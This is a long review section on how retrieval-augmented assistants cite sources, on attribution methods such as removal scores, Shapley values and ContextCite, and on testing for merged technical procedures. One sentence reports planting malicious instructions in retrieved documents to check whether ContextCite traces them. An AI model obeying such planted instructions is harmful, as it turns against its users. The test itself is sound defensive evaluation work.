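Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to look for a mechanism behind citation in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document, then copied activations from one run into the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer word were not among the strongest influences.

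They also applied a 20% boost to the parts of the model that favoured citing. This restored the citation in more than 90% of cases where the model had left it out, with almost no effect on whether the answer was correct. Citing and answering are therefore at least partly separate processes in this model. If the same holds for larger models, an assistant could cite a passage because it mentions "model 300", even if the passage doesn't support the answer.

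### How an author's name changes the citations

Information about a document can also change what a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral, Llama3 and GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of two standard sets. Each question came with several retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers ran the questions without author labels, then with labels showing whether a human or a language model had written each document, and then with those labels swapped.

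Adding the labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18%. The table gives results for one question set, whose answers were in documents written by people. Citation precision is the share of citations that point to the right document.

| Model | Precision with the right document labelled "human" | Precision with it labelled "LLM" | Correct answers under the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 53.4% | 44.0% | 77.4% and 77.2% |
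| Llama3 | 59.9% | 44.8% | 79.0% and 76.2% |
| GPT-4 | 66.1% | 60.3% | 77.6% and 75.8% |

The models favoured documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had rewritten the text. The citations changed far more than the answers did, which fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that the two are partly separate.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. The right document always carried one label and the wrong documents always carried the other, so the label alone was enough to identify the right document. Labels in a real collection would be more mixed. All three models are also now old. The result is still a reason to test whether details such as an author's name or department affect an assistant's citations. An approval stamp might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test one.

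### Right answers with the wrong source

A model can answer a question correctly and still give the wrong citation. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and mark the part of the page that contained the evidence.

An automatic pipeline wrote the questions and identified the evidence. It hid one piece at a time from a strong model and recorded that piece as crucial if the model could no longer answer. Questions that a model could answer without any document were dropped. A strict score gave credit only when both the answer and the marked region were right.

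| Model | Answer score out of 100 | Strict score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first, second and fourth models in the table answered almost equally well, yet their strict scores differ by up to 58 points. Scoring only the answers would not have shown this difference. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a similar gap on scientific questions, where GPT-5.5 had the highest score for answer relevance, 0.756, but scored only 0.417 for faithfulness to the documents it cited.

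CiteVQA's strict score may understate how well some models identify their sources. Marking a region requires page coordinates, so a model could use the right paragraph and still draw the box in the wrong place. A fact can also appear in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that this happens often in long documents and that scoring against a single correct location wrongly penalises citations to the others. CiteVQA's masking would reject a question if another copy in the collected evidence still gave the answer, but it would not catch a copy the pipeline had missed.

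### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC tested citations in web research. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models that could search the web and write reports. Software extracted each sentence and its citation, fetched the cited page, and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual verdicts to calibrate the judge.

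| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 commercial models cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but their factual accuracy ranged from 39% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored highest on CiteVQA, so doing well on supplied documents does not guarantee doing well on the open web.

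More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to combine. This is plausible, but they did not examine how the errors arose.

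Some of the low scores probably come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the earlier sentences that had no citation. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the model would lose points for the others. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The study excludes assistants that answer from an organisation's own documents, so it provides no error rate for them.

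Step 1 of the pump answer would pass all three checks if it cited Manual A, because none of them tests whether the cited page applies to the user's case.

### Measuring influence by removal

Attribution measures which passage influenced a statement. A simple method is to take out one document at a time and see how much less likely the statement becomes. For a document d and a statement s:

influence of d on s = log P(s | all documents) − log P(s | all documents except d)

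The software can calculate log P(s) without having the model write a new answer. It gives the model the question, the documents and the answer up to the start of the statement, then reads off the probability of each token in the statement and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. A large positive difference between log P(s) with and without a document means that the document made the statement more likely, and a difference near zero means that removing it changed little.

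These invented figures are for "close the inlet valve":

| Documents in the prompt | log P | Probability | Influence of the missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.2 | 82% | |
| All except Manual A | −4.8 | 0.8% | 4.6 |
| All except Manual B | −0.3 | 74% | 0.1 |

The instruction is about 100 times less likely without Manual A, but only slightly less likely without Manual B. The instruction therefore came from Manual A, whichever document the assistant cites.

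*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains why removing passages can find errors that a check for support would miss. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, no document supports the statement, so a search for support finds nothing. Removing the misread passage would still make the statement less likely, which identifies that passage as the source of the error.

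### When removal gives a misleading score

One-at-a-time removal works poorly when documents overlap. Suppose the collection also contains a supervisor's note with the same instruction as Manual A. If either document is removed, the model can still take the instruction from the other, so both score near zero. When an answer requires two documents, each gets full credit because removing either one destroys the answer. This happens, for instance, if one document states that this pump uses "procedure K" and the other describes procedure K.

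The Shapley value, a method from game theory, shares the credit more fairly. It averages how much each document adds across every order in which the documents could enter the prompt. The next table compares the two methods for a pair of documents, using invented values of log P.

| | Same instruction in both | Useful only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents present | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Only one present | −0.3 | −4.8 |
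| Neither present | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Removal score of each | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ × (4.5 + 0.1) = 2.3 | ½ × (0 + 4.6) = 2.3 |

The Shapley values add up to the total effect of 4.6 in both cases, unlike the removal scores. But they are also identical in both cases, so a developer needs the rows above them to tell whether the documents duplicate or complete each other. Calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires evaluating every possible subset of the documents, and ten documents have 1,024 subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

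The model's memory can hide a document's contribution to an answer, as a duplicate document can. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that the command "df.append()" works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the statement.

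Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on three open models, before and after training the models on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings from before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They treat this as a failure of the methods, but the trained model may have relied less on the passages, in which case the scores correctly reflected the change. Either way, a low score is no reason to discard a document as evidence. The problem should be smaller for private manuals than for common instructions such as switching off the power.

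Text the model has already written can also hide a document's influence. If the answer opens with "With the inlet valve closed, follow these steps", step 1 remains likely even without Manual A, because the model can repeat its own introduction. It helps to test a claim where it first appears.

### ContextCite and later methods

Testing ten passages takes only eleven calculations per statement, but testing every sentence separately takes many more. ContextCite reduces the number by removing random groups of sentences. It records the probability of the statement each time and fits an equation to the results:

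log( P / (1 − P) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to fit the weights for a text of 98 sentences.

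Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, it matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights, gradients or the similarity between the source and the statement. In another test, they planted malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can find a single dominant source, but a merged step with several weak influences would be harder to trace.

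Random removal also helps with duplicates, because it sometimes removes both copies at once. But the equation only adds up separate effects, so it cannot properly describe two passages that have an effect only in combination.

Later methods need even less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which uses removals to learn which of a model's attention weights are good signs of influence. AT2 can then score new answers mostly from those weights, and it performs about as well as methods that need many removals.

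In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of model runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. To estimate every removal score with an error of about ε, their method needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. The proof assumes that the model's output responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, and the researchers tried it on a model of only 1 billion parameters. Because it still scores the removal of one part at a time, two copies of an instruction would both get low scores, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

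Many organisations use a model through an API and cannot inspect it. The method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) needs only the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial services provide, whereas ContextCite in its standard form needs the model's full output distribution. If a service returns only text, a developer can ask the question ten times with Manual A in the prompt and ten times without it. If "close the inlet valve" appears nine times with the manual and never without it, the manual almost certainly caused the model to include that step. This test is coarser, and detecting a weak influence would take many more runs.

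### Combining the trace with attribution

The trace shows which documents support a step, and removal shows which ones influenced it. Together they narrow down the fault:

| Result of the trace | Result of removal | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a passage that does not apply supports the step | That passage has a high score | The model used the wrong document, as in step 1 |
| No passage supports the step | One passage has a high score | The model misread that passage or added to it |
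| No passage supports the step | No passage has a high score | The model filled a gap from memory, which is likely for step 5 |
| An applicable passage supports the step | No passage has a high score | The model knew the step already, or several passages contain it |
| An applicable passage supports the step | That passage has a high score | The model used a suitable document |

Even in the last case, somebody still has to check the order of the steps and look for omissions. The removal score can't replace the check of scope either. If the technician had asked only about "the pump", Manual A would get the same score at a site with a model 200, where closing the valve is correct, as at a site with a model 300, where the valve has to stay open.

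## Testing an assistant for merged procedures

Tracing explains one bad answer, but to find out how often an assistant merges procedures, testers have to ask it many questions and score the answers. The most common scoring method can miss this error.

### Scoring the whole procedure

The pump answer gets very different scores depending on what the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | Result | Score |
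|---|---|---|
| Steps that a retrieved passage supports | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Steps that come from the governing document | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Manual B's steps that appear in the answer | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Procedures that are right as a whole | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Developers usually measure support, under the name of faithfulness:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

If every answer resembled this one, the assistant would score 80% for faithfulness without ever giving a usable procedure. The 40% and 67% figures help a developer see what went wrong, but a technician can't use an answer that gives two thirds of the procedure and omits the valve position.

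Under whole-procedure scoring, an answer passes only if it includes every required step of the governing document, keeps the order where order matters, and adds nothing that conflicts with the document or falls outside its scope. The rule needs to allow some variation, because two correct procedures can differ in wording and detail. *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of how-to instructions, uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference procedure, flag only critical failures, and identify the steps involved in each. In one example, a fruit dip recipe ends with storing the leftovers, a step missing from the reference recipe. This doesn't count as a failure because the extra step is sensible and harmless.

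Step 5 of the pump answer, logging the alarm, looks like the same kind of addition, but a tester who doesn't know the site should record it as unsupported.

### How small error rates add up

If an assistant gets each step right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the probability of getting all ten steps right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

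| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around to ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

An assistant that is 95% accurate on each step can get a whole procedure right at least half the time only if the procedure has 13 steps or fewer. At 99% accuracy, the limit rises to 68 steps. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore matter a great deal to someone following the whole procedure.

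The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects itself. Experiments in the same paper found that real models' accuracy varies between steps, and that they may fix some of their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) likewise describes accuracy falling quickly over long sequences of simple steps, mostly in puzzles and algorithmic tasks.

The weakest assumption for manuals is that step errors are independent, because one bad choice can spoil many steps at once. Suppose two invented assistants both score 95% per step on ten-step procedures. One makes errors independently and gets 60% of procedures entirely right. The other picks the wrong manual for 5% of questions, gets every step wrong in those, and makes no other errors, so 95% of its procedures are right. If errors aren't assumed to be independent, a step score of 95% can mean that anywhere from 50% to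 95% of these procedures are right. The figure is 50% when no procedure contains more than one error, since ten steps with a 5% error rate each then spoil half the procedures. Finding the figure for a particular assistant requires scoring whole procedures.

An assistant can meet most of the requirements in a request but rarely meet all of them. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on requests based on 491 real queries to business assistants. Each request had several requirements, such as using a certain format, citing sources or pointing out conflicts between documents. When the prompt also contained irrelevant documents on similar topics, the best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, met 83.8% of the individual requirements, but only 26.8% of its answers met all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 83.3% and 25.3%. Some of these failures would be trivial, such as a badly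 formatted table, so 26.8% is not the share of answers that were safe to use.

### The same questions under three conditions

A total score also combines search errors with model errors. Testers can separate them by asking each question under three conditions: with only the governing document in the prompt, with similar documents added, and with a search of the full collection. If the model fails with only the governing document, it has trouble reading that document. If it fails only after testers add similar documents, it is using the wrong document or merging several. Errors that appear only with the full search usually mean that the search missed the governing document.

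*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test that Seekr, an American software company, ran using this design. Ben Faircloth, who leads AI research there, asked two language models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Statements for different years are nearly identical except for their figures, so they are a fair stand-in for manuals of related pumps.

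| Model | Correct statement only | Similar statements added | Full search, answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 87.5% | 30.4% |

Most of the loss came from the search, which often selected the wrong year's statement. The percentages for the full search cover only the questions the assistant answered, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others. An assistant that declined its hardest questions would score better on the rest. Still, a developer with results like these should fix the search first.

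The drop after adding similar statements is more relevant to merging, because the correct statement was still in the prompt. The drop was eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. If the added statements had no effect, any answer that changed would be as likely to improve as to get worse. If only eight of Llama's answers changed, all eight would get worse by chance about 0.4% of the time. For four changes in Qwen's answers, the chance is about 6%. This is good evidence of an effect for Llama and weak evidence for Qwen. The evidence would be weaker for both if some answers improved while a larger number got worse.

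A sample of 80 questions gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect, since a score of 85% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 91%. Both models date from 2024. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result, because it describes itself in a press release (Seekr, 2026) as a leader in "explainable" AI, and the study used attribution to show that models had drawn on the wrong statement. The design is still sound, and any organisation can repeat it on its own documents.

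A test for merged procedures should vary the order of the documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) placed the passage with the answer far from the question, in the middle of the prompt, or next to the question, with one or two distracting passages around it. Wherever the answer passage was placed, the small model tested was less accurate than when it received that passage alone.

Newer models have faced a similar comparison on longer tasks. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, simulated customer support at a financial company, with about 700 linked documents. An agent talks to a simulated customer, finds the company's procedure and changes the customer's account. As *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains, a task succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, which makes this a form of whole-procedure scoring. There are 97 tasks. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded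 Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces the results:

| Model | Right documents supplied | Search by embeddings | Agent's own search commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 23.5% | 25.5% |

The agents scored 7 to 21 percentage points lower when they had to search for the documents. Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best model failed three tasks out of five, whereas Seekr's much older models read single figures correctly more than nine times out of ten. Some failures may come from the conversation or from misuse of the account tools, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models merged procedures. They do show that accuracy on single facts is a poor guide to whether an assistant can carry out a whole procedure. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

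### Troubleshooting a ship

The study by Rossi and colleagues comes closer to the pump case because it used real troubleshooting procedures from Fincantieri, a large shipbuilder. Fincantieri's system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. The researchers picked 25 sets of symptoms at random and asked about each in four ways, using either the manual's own terms or generic synonyms, and either naming the right manual or leaving it out. To keep the documents private, they ran everything locally, on versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They repeated each question and varied the models, settings and passage lengths, which produced 135,000 answers.

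There were too many answers to read by hand, so three other language models rated how similar each one was to the correct procedure, from 1 to 10. Vaguer wording and a missing manual name lowered these ratings only a little. The researchers then read the answers of the best model, Qwen, themselves. They recorded whether each answer had all the steps, had only some of them, or was unrelated to the correct procedure. The table lists complete answers with extra steps separately.

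| Question | All steps, nothing extra | All steps plus extra ones | Only some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, manual named | 36% | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| Generic terms, manual named | 36% | 12% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, manual not named | 24% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Generic terms, manual not named | 12% | 12% | 20% | 56% |

On a trial set of 33 questions, the combined automatic ratings had a respectable correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. But they did not capture the most important pattern in the results, which was that the share of wrong answers rose from 8% to 56% across questions with nearly equal automatic difficulty ratings.

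Even with the best wording, only 9 of the 25 answers had every step and nothing extra. Some of the extra steps may be useful advice from elsewhere in the manuals rather than errors, but the review did not sort them by origin. It also had no category for steps in the wrong order. Each row covers only 25 questions, so a single answer changes a figure by four percentage points.

The researchers also deleted the right procedure from the collection but left the description of its symptoms. Wrong answers rose to 52% for the best wording and 72% for the vaguest. In answers from tests like this one, without the right procedure, they found several procedures combined into one, procedures reused from other faults, and advice too general to follow. The study therefore shows that small models merge real procedures when the right one is missing, but the researchers did not count how often this happened.

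Another automatic score, BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference text, fell by less than 10% on average when the procedure was missing. Rossi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could still suggest the correct procedure in most cases. But when they read Qwen's answers themselves, they found at most 36% complete under any of the four wordings, which contradicts that interpretation.

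Qwen also gave all the steps for 28% of the best-worded questions when the collection was empty. Some procedures are easy to guess. For example, the manual's only instruction for a faulty accelerometer is to replace it. Testers should therefore run their questions once without any documents and set aside those the model can still answer, because a correct answer to one of them does not show that the assistant used the right manual.

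Rossi and colleagues conclude that such an assistant is useful if it shows its sources and an expert checks the procedure. That seems fair for the best-worded questions. The models tested were far smaller than those behind most commercial assistants. Those assistants would probably do better, but finding one procedure among hundreds of similar ones would still be difficult.

### Searching once or repeatedly

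A natural response to a poor search is to let the model search again. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), all at the insurer Manulife, compared searching once with searching repeatedly on tasks that require following a long manual from start to finish. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer current but is much stronger than the models in the Fincantieri and Seekr studies.

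In one task, GPT-5 read 1,000 hospital discharge summaries and assigned the official diagnosis codes, about 13 per patient, using some 3,400 pages of rules and code lists. In the other, it calculated the offence level for 200 US federal criminal cases, which determines the recommended sentence together with the defendant's criminal history. It used four methods: searching once, searching over several rounds, opening sections of the manual with browsing tools, and passing the case through a series of workers, each responsible for one stage.

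| Method | All codes right | Correct codes found | Offence level right | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1% | 33% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Repeated search | 1% | 37% | 11% | 2.80 |
| Browsing tools | 1% | 27% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Specialised workers | 0.7% | 27% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

Repeated search helped a little. It found more of the right codes and got seven more criminal cases right, but did not complete any more patients' records. The browsing agent calculated the most offence levels correctly but had the largest average error, because its wrong answers were further off than those of the other methods. The specialised workers' score is probably too low, because a content filter stopped 35 of their 200 criminal cases early.

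Soni and colleagues examined 50 unsuccessful runs of the browsing agent and noted where each first went wrong. In 38, the agent became inconsistent with the case as a whole, usually because it chose the wrong family of codes or the wrong guideline early and then followed it coherently. Seven runs stopped too soon, and five left out a required element. The usual error resembles taking Manual A and following it faithfully, so checking each step against the previous one would not reveal it.

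The 1% figure understates the model's performance, because one disputed code out of 13 counts as failure and professional coders also disagree with one another. But no method found more than 37% of the correct codes, so disagreement can't explain most of the shortfall. The reference answers for the criminal cases are also imperfect, because they are levels that one side proposed to the court. The researchers preferred the government's proposals and checked the answers against the case documents, but a court might have settled on a different level.

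### When a language model does the scoring

Reading whole procedures takes time, so many organisations let a language model do it. The Fincantieri ratings show what can go wrong when that model is asked only for general similarity. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a more specific judge, designed for technical support at Dell. It receives the customer's case, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the assistant's reply, and gives eight scores between 0 and 1. The Resolution Alignment score falls if the reply skips a required step, repeats something the customer has already tried, or recommends a prohibited action.

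In one example, a customer's firmware update has failed. The retrieved article requires software version 2.14 before the firmware patch, but the assistant recommends the patch without checking the version. Scores for retrieval and support can both still be high, because the search found the right article and the article includes the instruction to apply the patch. The error shows up only in a score for the order of steps.

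The choice of score even changed which model looked better. These are the results for the longer questions:

| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Resolution Alignment | 0.68 | 0.82 |

An organisation that chose by faithfulness would pick the model that was worse at following the documented workflow.

Two experts reviewed 60 of the replies, and the judge's verdict on Resolution Alignment matched theirs 84% of the time. An error rate of about one in six is tolerable for comparing two versions of an assistant over hundreds of questions, but too high for approving individual procedures. The framework also combines the eight scores into a weighted total, with Resolution Alignment counting for 10%. A reply that skips a vital prerequisite could score zero on that measure and full marks on the others, and still get 0.90. An answer that leaves a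 prerequisite out of a procedure should fail outright.

A judge that checks only support can also accept a citation that contains the right number but refers to the wrong thing. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) tested this by taking calculations from financial documents and redirecting one citation to another cell with the same number, perhaps from a different year. The arithmetic and the answer stayed the same, but the meaning of the cited figure changed. An automatic checker accepted four of six clear mismatches, including citations from the wrong period and with the wrong status that scored close to 0.95. Six cases are too few to give an error rate, but the same kind of mistake would let a merged procedure pass.

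Testers can check whether a judge notices merged steps by planting some. *StepBench* (2026) tests language models this way on 6,885 procedures. In one task, it replaces a step with a similar one from another procedure in the same category, and the model has to find the replacement. Other tasks remove a step or shuffle the order. A tester could do the same with the pump manuals by taking Manual B's procedure, changing "leave the inlet valve open" to Manual A's "close the inlet valve", and giving the result to the judge as if it came from the assistant. A judge that accepts the altered procedure is no use for measuring merged procedures, however well it agrees with people on other questions.

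### Building a test set

Ordinary questions that someone collects from a help desk will contain few hard cases, so a tester has to add them on purpose. For the pumps, a small set could look like this:

| Question | Correct response | Telltale wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| How do I clear the low-pressure alarm on the model 300? | Manual B's procedure | "Close the inlet valve" points to Manual A |
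| How do I clear it on the model 200? | Manual A's procedure | "Vent the casing" points to Manual B |
| How long do I wait before resetting the 300? | Manual B has no waiting step | "5 minutes" points to Manual A, "15 minutes" to Document C |
| How do I clear the low-pressure alarm? | Ask which model it is | Any procedure given without asking |
| How do I clear it on the model 400? | The documents do not cover this model | Any procedure at all |

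The questions about the 300 and the 200 form a pair in which the correct answer changes with the model number. A tester should count the pair as correct only if both answers are correct. An assistant that ignored the model number and always gave Manual B's procedure would get half of these questions right but would fail every pair. Fan and colleagues used the same principle when they paired questions inside and outside a rule's scope.

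Different versions of a document are an easy source of question pairs. Stuhlmann and colleagues drew their legal questions from 355 dated versions of only five British Acts. An organisation can compare two editions of a manual with ordinary software and turn each difference into a pair of questions, one for each edition. The questions can name the edition or, for a harder test, leave it out, in which case the correct answer is the one in the current edition.

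The wrong documents in the collection need as much thought as the questions. For each question, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) aims for 20 outdated documents, five old documents with newer dates, and five copies of a correct document with a name or value changed. The redated documents are worth imitating because an old manual gets a new date when somebody uploads it again, and an assistant that prefers recent files will then prefer the wrong edition.

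#### Questions with the deciding detail left out

Real users leave details out of their questions. In Dell's sample of support cases, the shorter questions averaged three and a half words, although the judge could also read the case description. For FailSafeQA, a test of 24 models on financial documents, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) at the company Writer rewrote questions to be less complete, less expert or less correctly written.

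When testing a question about a procedure, the tester should remove the one detail that determines which document applies. The assistant passes if it asks for that detail, or if it gives both procedures and labels each with its equipment model. A general request for more information isn't enough, because it doesn't tell the technician which detail matters. The test set also needs questions where the same detail makes no difference, or an assistant could pass by always asking for it.

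#### Questions the documents do not answer

The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to delete the governing document and keep the rest of the collection, as Rossi and colleagues did. The model is more likely to attempt an answer when related documents remain than when the collection is empty. FailSafeQA also includes irrelevant and empty documents, which test whether an assistant detects a failed upload.

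Large models still did badly on such questions in EnterpriseRAG. Of the 227 requests whose documents lacked the necessary evidence, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 42.7%, the most of the 13 models, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6%, the fewest. Miao and colleagues also gave the models 309 requests with contradictory documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best, pointing out the contradiction in 44.3% of cases, while GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 26.9%. An assistant that does well on missing evidence may therefore still fail to detect conflicting manuals, so the set needs both kinds of question. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a reason to test a newer model but shouldn't be used to predict its results.

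A test should count wrong answers to answerable questions separately from made-up answers to unanswerable ones. A developer might reduce one rate while raising the other, and a single accuracy score would hide this. *Show Your Work* (2026), a November test of ten small open models on company filings, reports a "confident-wrong rate", which is the share of all answers that give a wrong value for an answerable question and still pass every automatic check. It counts invented figures for unanswerable questions as failed abstentions.

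#### Wrong answers that reveal their source

The right-hand column of the pump table follows an idea from *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records and lists known wrong answers for each task. In one task, the agent must find the combined balance of the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945, excluding the railroad account. The correct answer is about $6.68 billion. An agent that answers $7.32 billion has used the total that includes the railroad account. Another listed wrong answer differs from the correct one by a single misread digit.

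With a list like this, ordinary software can sort many of the errors by cause without measuring attribution. This sorting works best when the manuals give different values for the same step. If both pumps needed a 5-minute wait, you couldn't tell from the answer which manual the model had used.

#### How many questions, and how often

An assistant may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *τ-Knowledge* simulates a support desk and uses passᵏ as its main score, which counts a task only if the agent solves it in all k separate attempts. If an assistant gets a procedure right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the procedure right five times in a row only 33% of the time. The 33% figure is closer to what an organisation experiences when many technicians ask the same question.

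A small test set can reveal a problem, but a perfect score on one doesn't rule problems out. If an assistant makes no errors on n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is nearly 6% after 50 correct answers and 1% after 300. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Faraz tried 50 questions without discovering that the assistant mixed three products. A few pairs of questions whose answers differed between the products might have been more informative than another 50 ordinary questions.

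## Preventing merged procedures

An organisation can stop a merged procedure at any stage, from loading the documents to deciding whether to show the answer. Printing Manual B's procedure word for word would remove all three wrong steps from the pump answer. This works only if the assistant has picked Manual B, which depends on the labels, questions and filters used in earlier stages.

### Preparing the documents

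An assistant can't retrieve a manual that isn't in its index, so removing old editions prevents version errors more reliably than any later measure. However, somebody has to maintain the list of current documents, and the measure fails when nobody knows that a stray copy exists. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, describes an experiment on five public documents at the United Nations University in Tokyo. The index also held a few internal documents, probably left over from an earlier study. Answers to three of the 24 test questions cited these internal documents, and two of the reference answers used for scoring came from them.

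Some old editions have to stay in the collection because old machines are still in service. Each passage then needs a label with its product model, version, dates of validity and authority. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests such labels on 60 invented policy topics, each with four dated versions. When the search ranked passages by wording alone, its top result was outdated for 21 of 60 questions about the current rule. Giving dates 40% of the weight reduced this to four. A fuller score that also counted the authority of the source led to eight errors, and dropping authority from that score reduced them to one. This is probably because a high authority score can lift an old official version above the current one. The test was small and synthetic, but it suggests using authority to choose between documents that cover the same case and leaving it out of the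 ranking.

Software can also put the labels in the prompt for the model to read. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) tested which labels models use. Dates of validity raised scores by 22 points on questions such as which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for in 2012. The retrieved passages named two teams, and without dates GPT-4.1-mini chose the first. Source labels were almost entirely ignored. The same model never mentioned them in its written reasoning, and did so only 3% of the time when explicitly told to cite them. Telling the model to weigh passages by numerical confidence ratings lowered its score on dated questions by 19 points, because it then preferred highly rated passages with the wrong dates.

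The study did not test product models, and dates did not help with longer passages that described several events. Still, its results support using short labels that are directly relevant to the case, such as "Model 300, valid from March 2025". Software should enforce the rules about which sources have authority, since the language model may ignore them.

Each procedure should also stay in one piece. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) splits research papers at section boundaries, puts the section titles at the top of every passage and never cuts through a table. The same method would keep Manual B's steps together under the heading "Low-pressure alarm, model 300". Longer passages take up more of the prompt, and a procedure that exceeds the size limit (5,000 characters in that system) still needs a link to its continuation.

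Sometimes the best fix is to edit the source document. When Sun and colleagues converted Wikipedia's policy into separate rules, one stage replaced vague conditions such as "when appropriate" with ones a model could judge. Without that stage, the share of sentences fixed fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, the largest drop for any stage. No one has to convert a manual this way if it already has "Model 300 only" above the first step.

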